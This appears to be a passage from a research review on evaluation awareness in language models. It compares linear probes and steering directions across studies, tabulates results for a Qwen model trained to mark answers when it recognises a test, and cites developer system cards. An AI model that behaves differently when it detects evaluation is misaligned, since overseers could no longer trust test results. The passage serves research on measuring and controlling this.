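Wording is unlikely to explain why Manek's results differ from those of Chaudhary and colleagues, because both studies took their roughly 200 training questions from Nguyen and colleagues. The two studies tested different generations of Gemma and Llama, and Chaudhary and colleagues excluded Qwen from their main results. Noël attributes the disagreement to wording, but Noël's experiment shows only that a different wording could have changed the sign of either trend.

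The published training questions also vary more than the text within one of Noël's framings. Directions from separate halves of the published set agreed at 0.93, so the researchers had already averaged over some variation in wording. But all of them are yes-or-no questions, so this averaging cannot show what direction another format would give.

Noël's reanalysis partly supported the trend reported by Chaudhary and colleagues. Correcting for the choice of the best layer lowered the trend's correlation with model size only from 0.60 to 0.56. However, Noël did not run the random-sign control on Chaudhary and colleagues' 15 models. Layers and test prompts also seem to be swapped in two of the released score files, and whether the published trend is positive or negative depends on which arrangement is right. Manek's finding about depth is less certain. When Noël resampled the test prompts, the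 best layer typically moved across 26 per cent of the network, and in one case across 83 per cent. Neither group appears to have published a reply.

Noël's main results come from four small open models, and the two later families only go up to 32 billion parameters. The 36 combinations were designed rather than sampled from prompts that researchers would normally write. Noël criticizes the method of measurement and leaves open whether models notice tests.

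### Newer probes and frontier models

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built directions for six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters from 16 pairs of prompts that contrast talking to an AI evaluator with talking to a real user. The best layer's AUROC was above 0.7 in every model. But the probe's scores barely predicted which responses would mention a test, with correlations below 0.19, close to those of random directions. Such mentions were rare, which limits what this comparison can show. Steering towards the test end of the direction still made models mention tests more often. By contrast, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found strong probe signals in 35 models but almost no change in behaviour in the three it steered at a single layer.

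Donnelly and colleagues created better labels by training Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without discussing the test in its reasoning. They could then compare prompts from the same dataset, so differences between datasets could not help the probe. The table shows results for a direction built from 16 pairs like those of Heidari and colleagues. The AUROC measures how well the direction predicted, just before the model began reasoning, whether the answer would contain the section sign.

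| Dataset | AUROC | Answers with the sign | Steered towards test | Steered towards deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User conversations (WildChat) | 0.477 | 14.8% | 37.5% | 0.9% |
| Reasoning problems (BBH) | 0.931 | 63.2% | 62.6% | 37.9% |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.494 | 11.7% | 56.4% | 0.2% |
| Triggers | 0.443 | 4.8% | 45.7% | 0.0% |

On three of the four datasets, the direction could not predict when the model would add the sign, but moving activations along the direction greatly changed how often the model added it. The high AUROC on the reasoning problems is misleading because the first word of each prompt almost completely predicted the sign. The best of ten probes had a median AUROC of 0.661. A direction based on Anthropic's published contrast prompts for Claude Opus 4.7 reached at most 0.56.

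These probes may have failed partly because the researchers fitted them before the extra training, which could have changed the relevant directions. The sign is also an imperfect label for awareness, because the model mostly added it when prompts looked like exam questions. It appeared in 99.7 per cent of answers on a multiple-choice knowledge test, but in 5 per cent of answers to a set of harmful requests when the prompt didn't announce an evaluation.

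Developers have started to use similar methods on frontier models. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with contrasts between fictional and real scenarios, which made the model mention tests less often. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this had only modestly affected its behaviour so far. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead measures how often the model reasons in writing about how it will be graded.

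Changes in behaviour after steering are also hard to interpret. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that a steering direction for evaluation awareness may overlap with the directions that control refusal. If a model refuses fewer harmful requests after steering, the steering may have suppressed evaluation awareness or weakened refusal directly.
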